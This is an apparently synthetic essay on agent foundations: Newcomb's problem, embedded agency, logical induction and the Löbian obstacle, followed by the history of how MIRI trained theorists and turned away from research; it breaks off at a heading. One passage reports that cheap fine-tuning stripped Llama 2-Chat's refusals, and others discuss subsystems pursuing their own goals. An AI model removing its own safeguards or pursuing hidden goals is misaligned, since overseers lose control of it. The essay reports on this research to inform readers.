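# The shrinking supply of agent foundations and alignment theory researchers, and whether it could be rebuilt

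## What agent foundations research is and what it takes to learn it

Agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to study what an agent is, how it should reason and choose when it is part of the world it reasons about, and when it can safely rely on another agent. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. The field has always been small, and its first employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, closed its agent foundations team in 2024. It is unclear how many researchers remain and how quickly anyone could train more.

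### The field and its neighbours

Agent foundations is part of alignment theory, which covers all alignment research that proceeds mainly by proof and conceptual argument. In experimental alignment work, by contrast, researchers train, test and inspect existing AI models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of AI safety research, describes agent foundations as the search for philosophical clarity and formal definitions of concepts such as agency, optimisation and abstraction. Researchers hope to understand agents in a way that does not depend on what they run on, to find out which kinds of safe agent are impossible, and eventually to design agents that stay safe when they examine and change themselves.

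Three research programmes lie near the boundary of agent foundations. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy leads work on infra-Bayesian learning theory, which aims to describe learning agents, human and artificial, precisely enough to define what it means for two of them to be aligned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on heuristic explanations, which are formal accounts of a neural network that should predict its outputs at least as accurately as running it on samples would. The research group Timaeus and others use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to detect structure forming inside a network during training.

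Kosoy's programme is the closest to agent foundations because it still studies an idealised agent. ARC and Timaeus study trained networks, so they can test their predictions on them. These classifications are partly a matter of convention, and any count of theorists depends on them. Arb Research, for example, files the singular learning theory work under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, rather than theory.

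### Newcomb's problem

A puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 illustrates the subject well. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes it as follows. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who was right in 99% of earlier cases put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both.

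| Choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Expected value, given the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 (99%) | $0 (1%) | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 (1%) | $1,000 (99%) | $11,000 |

The last column multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results, as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) does for the same case. For taking both boxes, that is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen, which by the table's figures is taking one box. Because the million is so much larger than the thousand, taking one box comes out ahead at any accuracy above 50.05%.

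Causal decision theory holds that only the effects of an act should count, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. If q is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is. The predictor's 99% accuracy doesn't affect the calculation, because the agent can no longer change the prediction or what is in the box. Agents who reason like this typically leave with $1,000.

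Causal decision theorists know this and answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational person should not feel foolish for doing badly in a situation built to punish rational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to the act she expects, not to how the agent reasons, so anyone who can be relied on to take one box gets the million.

Evidential reasoning also has a problem case. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though giving up does nothing for its health. A causal agent smokes. (Some refinements of the evidential view get this case right, but they then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.) *Functional Decision Theory* proposes that an agent should ask which output of its own decision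 procedure would lead to the best result. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of that procedure, so the prediction depends on the procedure's output and the agent takes one box. The lesion contains no such model, so the agent's choice has no bearing on whether it has the lesion, and it smokes.

That looks like the best of both, but it leaves a problem unsolved. To compare its options, the agent has to imagine a fixed mathematical function giving an output it doesn't actually give, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of what follows from a mathematical falsehood. There is also no consensus among philosophers on how accurate the puzzle's predictor must be, according to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026). If the predictor is right 90% of the time, a person might reasonably suspect that they are among the 10% she gets wrong, but that suspicion is much harder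 to maintain if she is right 99.99% of the time.

This set-up is less exotic than it sounds for software, because two machines can run the same code and one program can read another's source. In a related puzzle, the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and a perfect copy of its reasoning choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Causal agents defect, by the same argument as before, and get $1,000 each.

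### Agents inside the world they reason about

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats such puzzles as symptoms of one underlying difficulty, illustrated by two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside. He acts on it only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside her world. She is smaller than it and made of the same stuff, so she can neither model all of it nor treat herself as fixed. Marcus Hutter's AIXI provides a good theory of Alexei's situation. AIXI is an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the environments it considers. There is no such theory for Emmy's situation. The study of agents in her position is called embedded agency, and Demski and Garrabrant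 divide it into four parts, which they warn are tangled together.

For an embedded agent, the first problem in decision theory is self-knowledge. An agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill may know its own code well enough to work out that it will take the $10. The probability of its taking the $5 is then zero, and the expected value of doing so is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Occasionally acting at random gives the agent some experience of each option, but that experience can mislead. For example, a would-be security guard who steals once, unpredictably, may get away with it, but an employer who judges character well won't hire someone who is disposed to steal.

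Embedded world-models are models of the world small enough to fit inside the agent that uses them. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence, and most of its guarantees assume that the true world is on the list. An agent smaller than its world cannot make a list that meets this assumption, so its beliefs can swing back and forth forever and its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad. It may also find, as its model improves, that the model no longer contains the things its goal refers to.

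Robust delegation is the problem of getting a more intelligent successor to serve the goals of the agent that built it. The builder usually cannot write those goals down exactly, and optimising hard for an approximation tends to make it a worse match for the real goals. One proposal, quantilisation, is to pick at random from the best 1% of a trusted range of actions, which caps the expected overestimate at 100 times the average error in that range. But an agent that does this has no particular reason to build successors that limit their optimisation in the same way.

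Subsystem alignment concerns conflict within the agent. A system that builds houses might create a component whose only goal is to build stairs. Such components can also arise by accident. A search through a rich enough space of programs may find one that pursues its own goal, and select it because that goal happened to coincide with high scores. For example, a search for a program that makes pizza may select one whose goal is to knead dough.

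### What logical induction achieved

The field has a definite result on one part of this. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about logic. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum, without calculating anything. Any real reasoner has to compute the digit, and until then needs a sensible way to be uncertain about it.

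*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) approached this through an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probabilities are the prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, roughly requires that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time (that is, reasonably fast) and risks only a limited amount can earn unlimited profits from those prices. The classical defence of probability theory requires that no bet at all can exploit the reasoner, whereas this requirement covers only the bets that a limited opponent could find.

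The researchers gave a computable algorithm that meets the requirement and proved that any reasoner meeting it has a long list of desirable properties. The reasoner comes to assign about 10% to the claim that a particular digit far into π is a 7, provided the digits are hard to predict. Its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. It learns what its own beliefs are without falling into paradoxes like "this sentence is false", and it trusts its later beliefs more than its present ones. The achievement was deriving so many properties from a single condition, because earlier writers had proposed many of them one at a time, with no clear idea of what a full solution would look like.

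The algorithm has no direct use. It wastes resources, makes no decisions, and offers guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Its inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Demski and Garrabrant defend this kind of work with an example in which a programmer complains that nobody would ever run a theorist's model. The theorist never meant it to be run, and wants to understand something that will also matter for programs people do run.

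### The Löbian obstacle

Tiling best shows what the mathematics is like to work with. It is the problem of when an agent will preserve chosen properties in its successors or its modified self. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) describes it more broadly as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives trust a technical definition, in which one agent trusts another if it would prefer not to modify the other when given the chance. Causal decision theory fails this test on Newcomb's problem because, before the predictor makes her prediction, a causal agent would rewrite its later self to take one box.

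In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the simplest case they could find, agents that act only on mathematical proof. The obstacle arises in four steps.

1. A parent agent and its successor both reason in the same formal system, T. It could be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The successor takes an action only after it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
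2. The parent inspects the successor's design and confirms this rule. It now knows that if the successor takes an action, then T proves the action safe.
3. The parent needs more than that. It needs to know that the action *is* safe. It cannot check every action in advance, because a successor whose every move the parent can foresee is no cleverer than the parent. So it needs a general principle: whatever T proves is true. With □P standing for "T proves P", the principle is □P → P, for every statement P.
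4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, closes this route. If T proves □P → P for some statement, then T already proves P. A system that accepts the principle for every statement therefore proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

Restricting the principle to claims about safety does not help, since T would then prove every action safe, harmful ones included.

The proof of the theorem is short. For any sentence P, there is a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", written □L → P. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, and from the two together it proves P. T can formalize this argument, so it proves □L → □P. The theorem assumes that T proves □P → P, so T also proves □L → P. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T therefore proves □L, and from □L and □L → P it proves P.

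The obvious repair is to have the parent reason in a stronger system, T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true. This system is consistent if T is sound, and it lets the parent trust a successor that reasons in T. But that successor can only trust something weaker than itself, and so on with each generation. A parent that starts a hundred levels up runs out of levels after a hundred generations. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because such levels are numbered by ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity, and any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

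Each step down takes away real ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and every strategy wins eventually. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any one fixed height, but not for all heights at once. Adding the principle that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true makes the general proof possible.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found cleverer repairs. In one of them, an infinite tower of systems each trusts the next under a carefully chosen condition, and strength never falls below a fixed floor. The price is that these systems also prove that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which is hardly a belief anyone wants in a capable machine. An agent can go wrong in the opposite direction too. Demski and Garrabrant describe the procrastination paradox, in which an agent trusts its future selves without good reason and puts off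 its task forever, since it could always do it later. (Demski's later research turns to agents that reason with probabilities, where Löb's theorem does not apply in this form.)

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to take the $5 instead of the $10. Suppose an agent searches for proofs about what each option would bring. One sentence it might try to prove is "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of this sentence, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, so by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

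### What a newcomer has to learn

Textbooks cover some of what these examples require. Löb's theorem and the hydra belong to proof theory, the study of what formal systems can and cannot prove. Logical induction requires probability and some theory of computation, and Newcomb's problem requires decision theory and a little game theory. Few university courses combine these subjects, but a good graduate student in mathematics could learn the ones they don't already know.

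Choosing the formalisation is harder. "Trust" can mean accepting another agent's proofs, giving its conclusions high probability, or not wanting to modify it, and each choice leads to different theorems. *Logical Induction* made progress by defining good reasoning under logical uncertainty as resistance to exploitation by efficient traders, a definition that did not follow from any axiom. The guarded tower passes every formal test its inventors set, but still seems to most readers the wrong answer. Telling a good formalisation from one that only passes its tests takes judgment, which newcomers get mostly by working beside someone who has it. This kind of skill, which is hard to write down, is called tacit knowledge.

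In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair, a researcher in the field, tries to explain why outsiders find the work puzzling. He sees it as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. It studies something in the real world, but its methods are almost entirely mathematical, and researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair spends his days reading mathematics, pacing and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed to run an experiment next. His model is Alan Turing, who in 1936 worked out what computation is without testing any machine.

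In a long comment beneath the essay, a critic made the case against. Humans are agents, at least roughly, and so are current AI models, which are easy to experiment on. If a theory of agency has no bearing on either, the critic saw little reason to expect it to hold for future systems. The critic also considered Turing a poor guide, because people remember the few pieces of pure thought that proved useful and forget the rest, and because computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. Another commenter answered that most experiments come to nothing as well, and that information theory and much of physics began as pure thought. The critic replied that those ideas lasted because scientists went on to test them.

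Critics are right that correct theorems are not evidence of relevance. Any competent logician can check the proof of the Löbian obstacle, but no proof can settle whether proof-seeking agents resemble the AI systems that people will build. An experimental paper usually includes a result that a funder or an employer can inspect, such as a measured change in how a model behaves. In agent foundations, the people best placed to judge whether a definition was well chosen are the few other researchers who have tried to formulate one.

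It also makes the work slow. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013, and twelve years later Demski and colleagues presented their results for agents that maximise expected utility as preliminary sketches. Researchers cannot check their ideas with experiments, so they depend on one another to find out when they are going wrong. Demski, who did secret research at MIRI, had the impression that the lack of outside feedback slowed it significantly.

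### The steps of the talent pipeline

The route from curious student to established researcher is often called a talent pipeline. It begins when someone with mathematical ability comes across these problems and finds them worth pursuing. They then take a course, join a reading group or attend a summer school to learn whatever logic, probability or decision theory their degree left out. Next, an experienced theorist mentors them in research, helping them pick a problem small enough to finish and telling them when a formalisation is leading nowhere. After that, they need a paid post or a grant that lasts long enough for work that may produce no results for a year or two. The last step is mentoring others.

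People can drop out at any point in their training, and money or effort spent on one step does little if the next is missing. If a summer school has no jobs beyond it, most of its students will end up in other work. The final step, learning from established researchers, matters more in theory than in experimental work, because a beginner in theory has only other theorists to learn from, while a beginner in experimental work can also learn a good deal by watching what a model does. If established researchers leave or stop teaching, the loss may go unnoticed for years, because those who remain keep publishing even though nobody is learning to replace them.

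## How MIRI trained theorists and lost confidence in their work, 2013 to 2023

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for its first four years it consisted of Yudkowsky alone. It then grew mainly as an outreach organisation, running a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and teaching people to reason better. In early 2013 it changed its name, gave up the conference, spun off the teaching as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and made mathematical research its main work. It had one full-time researcher at the end of that year and seven by early 2017. By late 2023 research was no longer its top priority.

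### The turn to mathematics

MIRI (2013) gave mostly practical reasons for the change. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to warn the public about advanced AI, and they had university prestige that MIRI could not match. Research on strategy, such as how AI might develop and which precautions would help, needed people with rare background knowledge, and most of the earlier analysis had not been written up clearly enough for newcomers to catch up. A well-stated mathematical problem could interest any mathematician with the right training, even one who did not care about AI. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours.

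Many of MIRI's problems were still philosophical, and it hoped to turn them into mathematics, much as Claude Shannon had done with information in 1948. It planned to try people out at small workshops before hiring them. Each workshop would cost only about $5,000 and would show who could do the work and under what conditions. MIRI modeled these on a workshop in November 2012, where four people had produced a new probabilistic logic in a week.

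### Workshops and the first hires

MIRI held five workshops in 2013, and 35 researchers attended at least one. The first lasted three weeks and the others a week each. Participants spent the first day or two in tutorials on open problems, then tried to make progress on them. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, executive director Luke Muehlhauser reported that 15 of the 35 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but that almost all were under 30 and had published little. MIRI received 227 serious applications between June and December. By the end of the year it had judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those had already attended a workshop. About half of the 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI.

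The workshops led to less independent research than Muehlhauser had hoped. Strong researchers often told him that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that it would take too much effort to understand. He also found that people who treated a problem as ordinary mathematics could work all day on something close to what MIRI needed without producing anything useful to it. Most of the progress came from people who had the safety problem in mind. This weakened the case for using mathematics to attract outsiders, because theorists had to understand MIRI's purpose as well as its research problems.

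Explaining the problems also took a lot of researchers' time. The paper on the Löbian obstacle took about two months of it, so MIRI tried a less time-consuming method in which Yudkowsky wrote freely in a Facebook group and other people turned his thoughts into readable posts.

In 2014 MIRI put most of its research effort into attracting newcomers and making the material easier to learn. It published a guide to the topics and papers a student should read, and the research agenda that gave agent foundations its name. It also began supporting local study groups called MIRIx. By early 2015 there were 14 active groups around the world, and about 85 people had attended at least one of their workshops, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). The *MIRIxUW workshop report* describes what one group did. One member explained a flaw in a proposed way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements,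 and suggested that the group help people learn logic from a standard textbook.

The first two researchers MIRI hired from its workshops took different routes. Nate Soares worked through much of a list of recommended courses that MIRI published online in March 2013. Muehlhauser credited the list with improving Soares's mathematics quickly enough for him to attend the December workshop, where he impressed the staff. Benya Fallenstein had attended four workshops and contributed several new results by the time MIRI (2014) announced both appointments in March. They started in April, so Soares had gone from the reading list to a research job in about a year. He became executive director in June 2015.

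Abram Demski took longer. He attended the July 2013 workshop and wrote up its main result, visited MIRI in 2014, and became a paid part-time associate in 2015. MIRI's *September 2016 newsletter* (2016) announced that he had accepted a research fellowship and would start in late 2016 or early 2017, after finishing his doctorate.

Scott Garrabrant also visited in 2014. At a workshop in 2015, he proposed a conjecture about how an agent might reason about choices it will not make. Sam Eisenstat, another participant in MIRI's research, showed that it and a revised version were false. Garrabrant worked as a paid associate, received a job offer because of that summer's events, and joined full time in December. Within a year he had developed logical induction, and by 2018 he led MIRI's agent foundations research.

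Soares, Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant all had a chance to show their ability before MIRI offered them jobs, because the problems were public and MIRI researchers were there to correct their work.

### Expansion in 2015 and 2016

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had brought the subject new attention and donors. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) described the organisation's summer events as an attempt to "loosen our talent bottleneck". They included six workshops and a three-week fellowship programme that MIRI sponsored. MIRI also began to pay its outside associates and opened an online research forum, where its researchers and collaborators posted 139 times that year. Malo Bourgon, who helped to run MIRI, gave these figures in *2015 in review* (2016). He reported that, as a result, MIRI gained four new full-time researchers and the team grew from three to six.

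The fellowship programme was the nearest thing the field had to a course. The 2016 version lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, from undergraduates to assistant professors and start-up founders. They spent four days on reasoning skills with CFAR, two on MIRI's research agenda and three on research together. The last three days went to forecasting practice, conversations with MIRI researchers and plans for later collaboration. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) credits the 2015 programme with one full-time and two part-time researchers. MIRI's whole research team had only three people at the start of 2015.

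| Year | Training and recruitment | Research staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5 workshops with 35 researchers | 1 full-time researcher at the end of the year |
| 2014 | 1 workshop; 14 MIRIx groups by early 2015 | 2 hires, for a team of 3 |
| 2015 | 6 summer workshops; 3-week fellowship; 36 MIRIx events | 4 hires, for a team of 6 |
| 2016 | 6 workshops; 16-day fellowship with 14 participants | 7 by March 2017 |
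| 2017 | Summer fellowship with 50 applications for 20 places | |
| 2018 | 8 workshops for engineers; summer fellowship with over 170 applications for 30 places; 9 summer and autumn interns | 3 hires |

MIRI (2016) announced that it would split its time between agent foundations and a new machine learning agenda led by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Three of its six workshops in 2016 concerned agent foundations and three the new agenda. The team grew more slowly than planned and missed its target of ten researchers.

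### Open Philanthropy's doubts and its money

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, assessed the quality of MIRI's research. It asked MIRI for its five best recent results, all from the agent foundations agenda. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed four of these results. One of the advisers, Paul Christiano, had written papers with MIRI researchers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the process ended with a day-long meeting.

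Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the total output under review to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would do considerably better. But one paper, a machine-checked proof about systems that reason about themselves, impressed its outside reviewer.

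There were two reasons to treat this verdict with caution. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not the research was good, reviewers would be unimpressed without longer discussions than they had time for. The prediction came true, but the reviewers could have been unimpressed because the research was weak or because they misunderstood it. The review also could not properly assess the fifth result, logical induction. Garrabrant had not yet written it up and MIRI wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

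Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 rather than a grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It recognised that MIRI had worked on AI risk when few others did, and that few people were clearly qualified to judge the research. It also expected the money to increase the number and variety of people working on AI safety without taking them from leading AI companies. It expected to need a stronger case for the research, or other new evidence of MIRI's value, to renew the grant after two years.

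Open Philanthropy changed its mind much sooner. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, by far the largest contribution MIRI had received, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). Open Philanthropy's page on the grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, attributes the change largely to one highly regarded machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. The funder also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then funded other groups. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but it now saw a real chance that the work would prove extremely valuable.

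One good review had helped to raise MIRI's grant from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. Agent foundations was hard to judge from outside, and so few reviewers were qualified that a single opinion could outweigh a long and careful assessment. MIRI received further grants of $2.65 million over two years in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. By then, the most important doubts about its work came from its own leaders.

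### The move to engineering

In 2017 MIRI shifted its main focus to a new set of research directions, while continuing its work on agent foundations. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) traces the new directions to ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. The most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains modern neural networks, with an equally widely applicable method of optimisation that would produce systems people could understand and direct. MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and to test some of the deeper alignment problems in software.

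Soares presented this as a new approach to the old goal, which he called deconfusion. By this he meant learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. As a child he had been confused about infinity in ways that the best mathematicians of 1700 would have recognised. By the age of 20 he no longer was, because later mathematicians had worked out the right concepts and he could learn them. He thought that people were still confused in this way about what it means for an AI system to optimise something, or for its developers to aim it at a goal.

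Soares also had a practical reason to prefer the new research. Previously, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its work was to add a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". Candidates needed research taste very similar to that of the existing researchers, and few had it. Soares now believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, partly because it was clearer what to try next in the new work. A project that could use more people was attractive because MIRI had more money than before and many of its staff were alarmed by the speed of machine learning progress.

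MIRI aimed to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. It hired three in 2018: Edward Kmett, a prominent developer in the programming language Haskell; James Payor, who came from a software start-up and had won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics; and Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had attended one of MIRI's new invitation-only workshops for engineers. MIRI ran eight of them in 2018. By its own count, one participant from that year joined full time, four became interns and about ten others had good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI's spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to $3.75 million in 2018.

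### Closed research

The new research was "nondisclosed by default", meaning results stayed inside MIRI unless it decided to release them. MIRI feared that its ideas might help people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. A method as broadly useful as gradient descent would help careless developers as well as careful ones. MIRI had this concern before it adopted the policy. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that MIRI had anxiously checked whether logical induction was dangerous before releasing it, even though it involved no practical engineering. Gretta Duleba, who joined later as communications manager, had heard that for a long time many at MIRI avoided even talking about how powerful AI could become, in case it encouraged others to go faster.

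Secrecy also saved researchers the time they would have spent writing for outsiders. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) says that Soares considered the effort spent on write-ups one of the main mistakes of that year. By 2018 he was putting little time into papers. A reader in the discussion thread *On MIRI's new research directions* found the secrecy policy sensible, saying that hard work of this kind needs unusual focus.

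But Soares's own account of deconfusion suggests that the policy would limit who could learn from MIRI's work. He pointed out that Michael Faraday had strong intuitions about electromagnetism but could pass them on only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell then expressed them in a few lines of mathematics, and a whole field could build on them. Insights kept inside one organisation can train only its own staff in this way.

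Soares wrote in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." Six months later MIRI still listed it as forthcoming, so students had no paper from which to learn how an experienced theorist had solved the problem.

Outsiders also lost a way to follow the field's progress. Garrabrant had predicted how much MIRI would achieve in five areas during 2018, and in MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) he scored its public results against those predictions. The results fell short in decision theory, embedded world-models and robust delegation, and matched his modest expectations in the other two areas. MIRI warned that the scores did not measure its overall progress, because more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. It then stopped making such predictions because it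 did not know what it would disclose.

The effect on recruitment was more mixed. MIRI offered more entry routes than ever, and some still suited mathematicians. Applications to the summer fellowship more than tripled between 2017 and 2018. The 2018 programme was more mathematical than the previous one, and participants published a burst of public posts at the end. Garrabrant published exercises that taught some of the field's basic tools, and he and Demski published *Embedded Agency*, which became the standard introduction to the field. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) still described the summer programme as aimed mainly at mathematicians.

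Outsiders could no longer contribute to MIRI's main project. Soares, Demski and Garrabrant had been able to study public problems and show MIRI what they could do with them. An engineer curious about the new research could not read its technical details, so MIRI had to bring people in before they could try the work. This was slower and more expensive. In 2018, MIRI spent about $170,000 on nine interns, who stayed for two and a half months on average. Blake Jones, who had spent a long career on low-level software, joined the research team only after a study fellowship he began in late 2019.

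Demski came to feel burned out by secret work, partly because he could not see how it would help. The idea at MIRI had always been that something would happen if the researchers found a good enough result, but he never knew what. His later impression was that secrecy had also slowed the research, though he acknowledged in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that some people at MIRI did not share this view. He still thought secrecy was right for research that could make AI dangerously capable.

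There is no fair test of who was right, because MIRI did not run an open version of the same project and Demski wrote after losing his job there. In its review of 2018, MIRI wrote that the new research was going significantly more slowly than it wanted, which is consistent with Demski's view. But it attributed this partly to the usual difficulties of developing software, which would have slowed an open project too. The case that secrecy harmed the research depends on guessing what outside critics would have noticed. The case that it harmed training is stronger, because people cannot learn from papers that were never written.

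### The 2020 admission

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody on the project expected it to end soon. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that it had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Soares could not tell whether they had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

MIRI's leaders made the decision in large part because they believed someone might build AI as capable as people before anyone knew how to align it. They therefore considered a promising project that moved too slowly no better than a failed one, and preferred to look for something else. Many at MIRI still had some hope for the theory, and a few stayed to try to rescue it. Others turned to new experiments, and some left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them.

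MIRI's problem was not a lack of money. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about three and a half times what it spent in 2017, and it held no winter fundraiser because its plans were too unsettled to present to donors. The extra spending went mostly to relocating staff and protecting them from COVID-19. In March, MIRI moved much of its operation to the countryside, where many researchers found they worked well together. Its account of the year doesn't mention the summer fellowship or the ten workshops for engineers it had planned.

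MIRI had abandoned its engineering project, but its public research on agent foundations was still producing new ideas. That year Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism. Evan Hubinger, another MIRI researcher, had started mentoring two newcomers to AI safety, and both had published work as a result.

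Outsiders, though, could not easily tell how far the bad news extended. Soares had said in 2018 that anyone not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either, because both addressed the same kind of confusion. When he later reported that the theory underlying the new work might be flawed, people who knew only the public research could not check whether the flaw affected that research too.

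### Growing pessimism, 2021 to 2023

MIRI did not find a replacement for its old project. In the 2020 update, it had considered housing several approaches, committing to a new one, or reviving parts of the old project. It had also said that its leaders were pessimistic about most alignment proposals from other groups, so joining a more popular line of research did not appeal to them. MIRI later described the next several years as a time of reorienting and exploring.

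By 2022 MIRI's leaders had become much more pessimistic. In April Yudkowsky published a half-joking announcement that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity", since it was not going to solve alignment in time. He and Soares gave their reasons in more serious essays that summer. They expected an AI system's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than any good behaviour its developers had trained into it. A system that seemed safe while it was weak could therefore become dangerous as it grew more capable, and if it was powerful enough to kill everyone, researchers would not get a second attempt. MIRI was still willing to fund speculative ideas and said it would put everything into one that offered significant hope, but it had not found one.

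These arguments about how hard alignment is and how little time remained weakened the case for training theorists. A new researcher might need years to become productive, and MIRI's leaders doubted that the field had that long. But the arguments gave no particular reason to prefer experiments to theory, and MIRI's leaders did not expect other groups' experimental programmes to succeed either.

Public interest in AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and MIRI saw an opportunity outside research. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote an article in *TIME* magazine calling for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, and he gave a TED talk. Duleba reported that MIRI, which was used to arguing with people in the technology industry, found audiences far more receptive than it had expected.

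In October MIRI (2023) announced that Bourgon had replaced Soares as chief executive. Soares said that morale had been low in recent years and that he, at least, had seen few hopeful paths. He said greater public awareness had helped somewhat, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to make use of it. MIRI had also hired a manager to support its existing researchers and build new teams. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget to fund the work he preferred. MIRI now put public communication ahead of research and expected to do so for the foreseeable future.

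## Why training programmes, employers and funders favoured experiments, 2021 to 2025

While MIRI's leaders were losing confidence in their own research, growing numbers of newcomers were entering AI safety, and most took up experimental work. Large language models, which learn to predict text and can then hold conversations and write code, gave them something to study directly. A beginner could download a model, change it and measure the difference within days.

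In 2023, for example, Simon Lermen and two colleagues retrained Llama 2-Chat, a model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, on a single graphics processor for less than $200. The largest version then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests. MATS, a large fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, lists the resulting paper among the work of its summer 2023 cohort. It is easy to see why the result matters, and another team can check it by repeating the experiment.

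Newcomers had other reasons to choose experiments. AI companies paid salaries for experimental work, fellowships lasted a few months and rewarded finished projects, and many people believed AI would soon become dangerous. Some of these reasons concern the value of theory, but others concern only how easily a mentor, employer or funder can judge it, and would have held theorists back even if everyone had thought their work important.

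### Theorists at MATS

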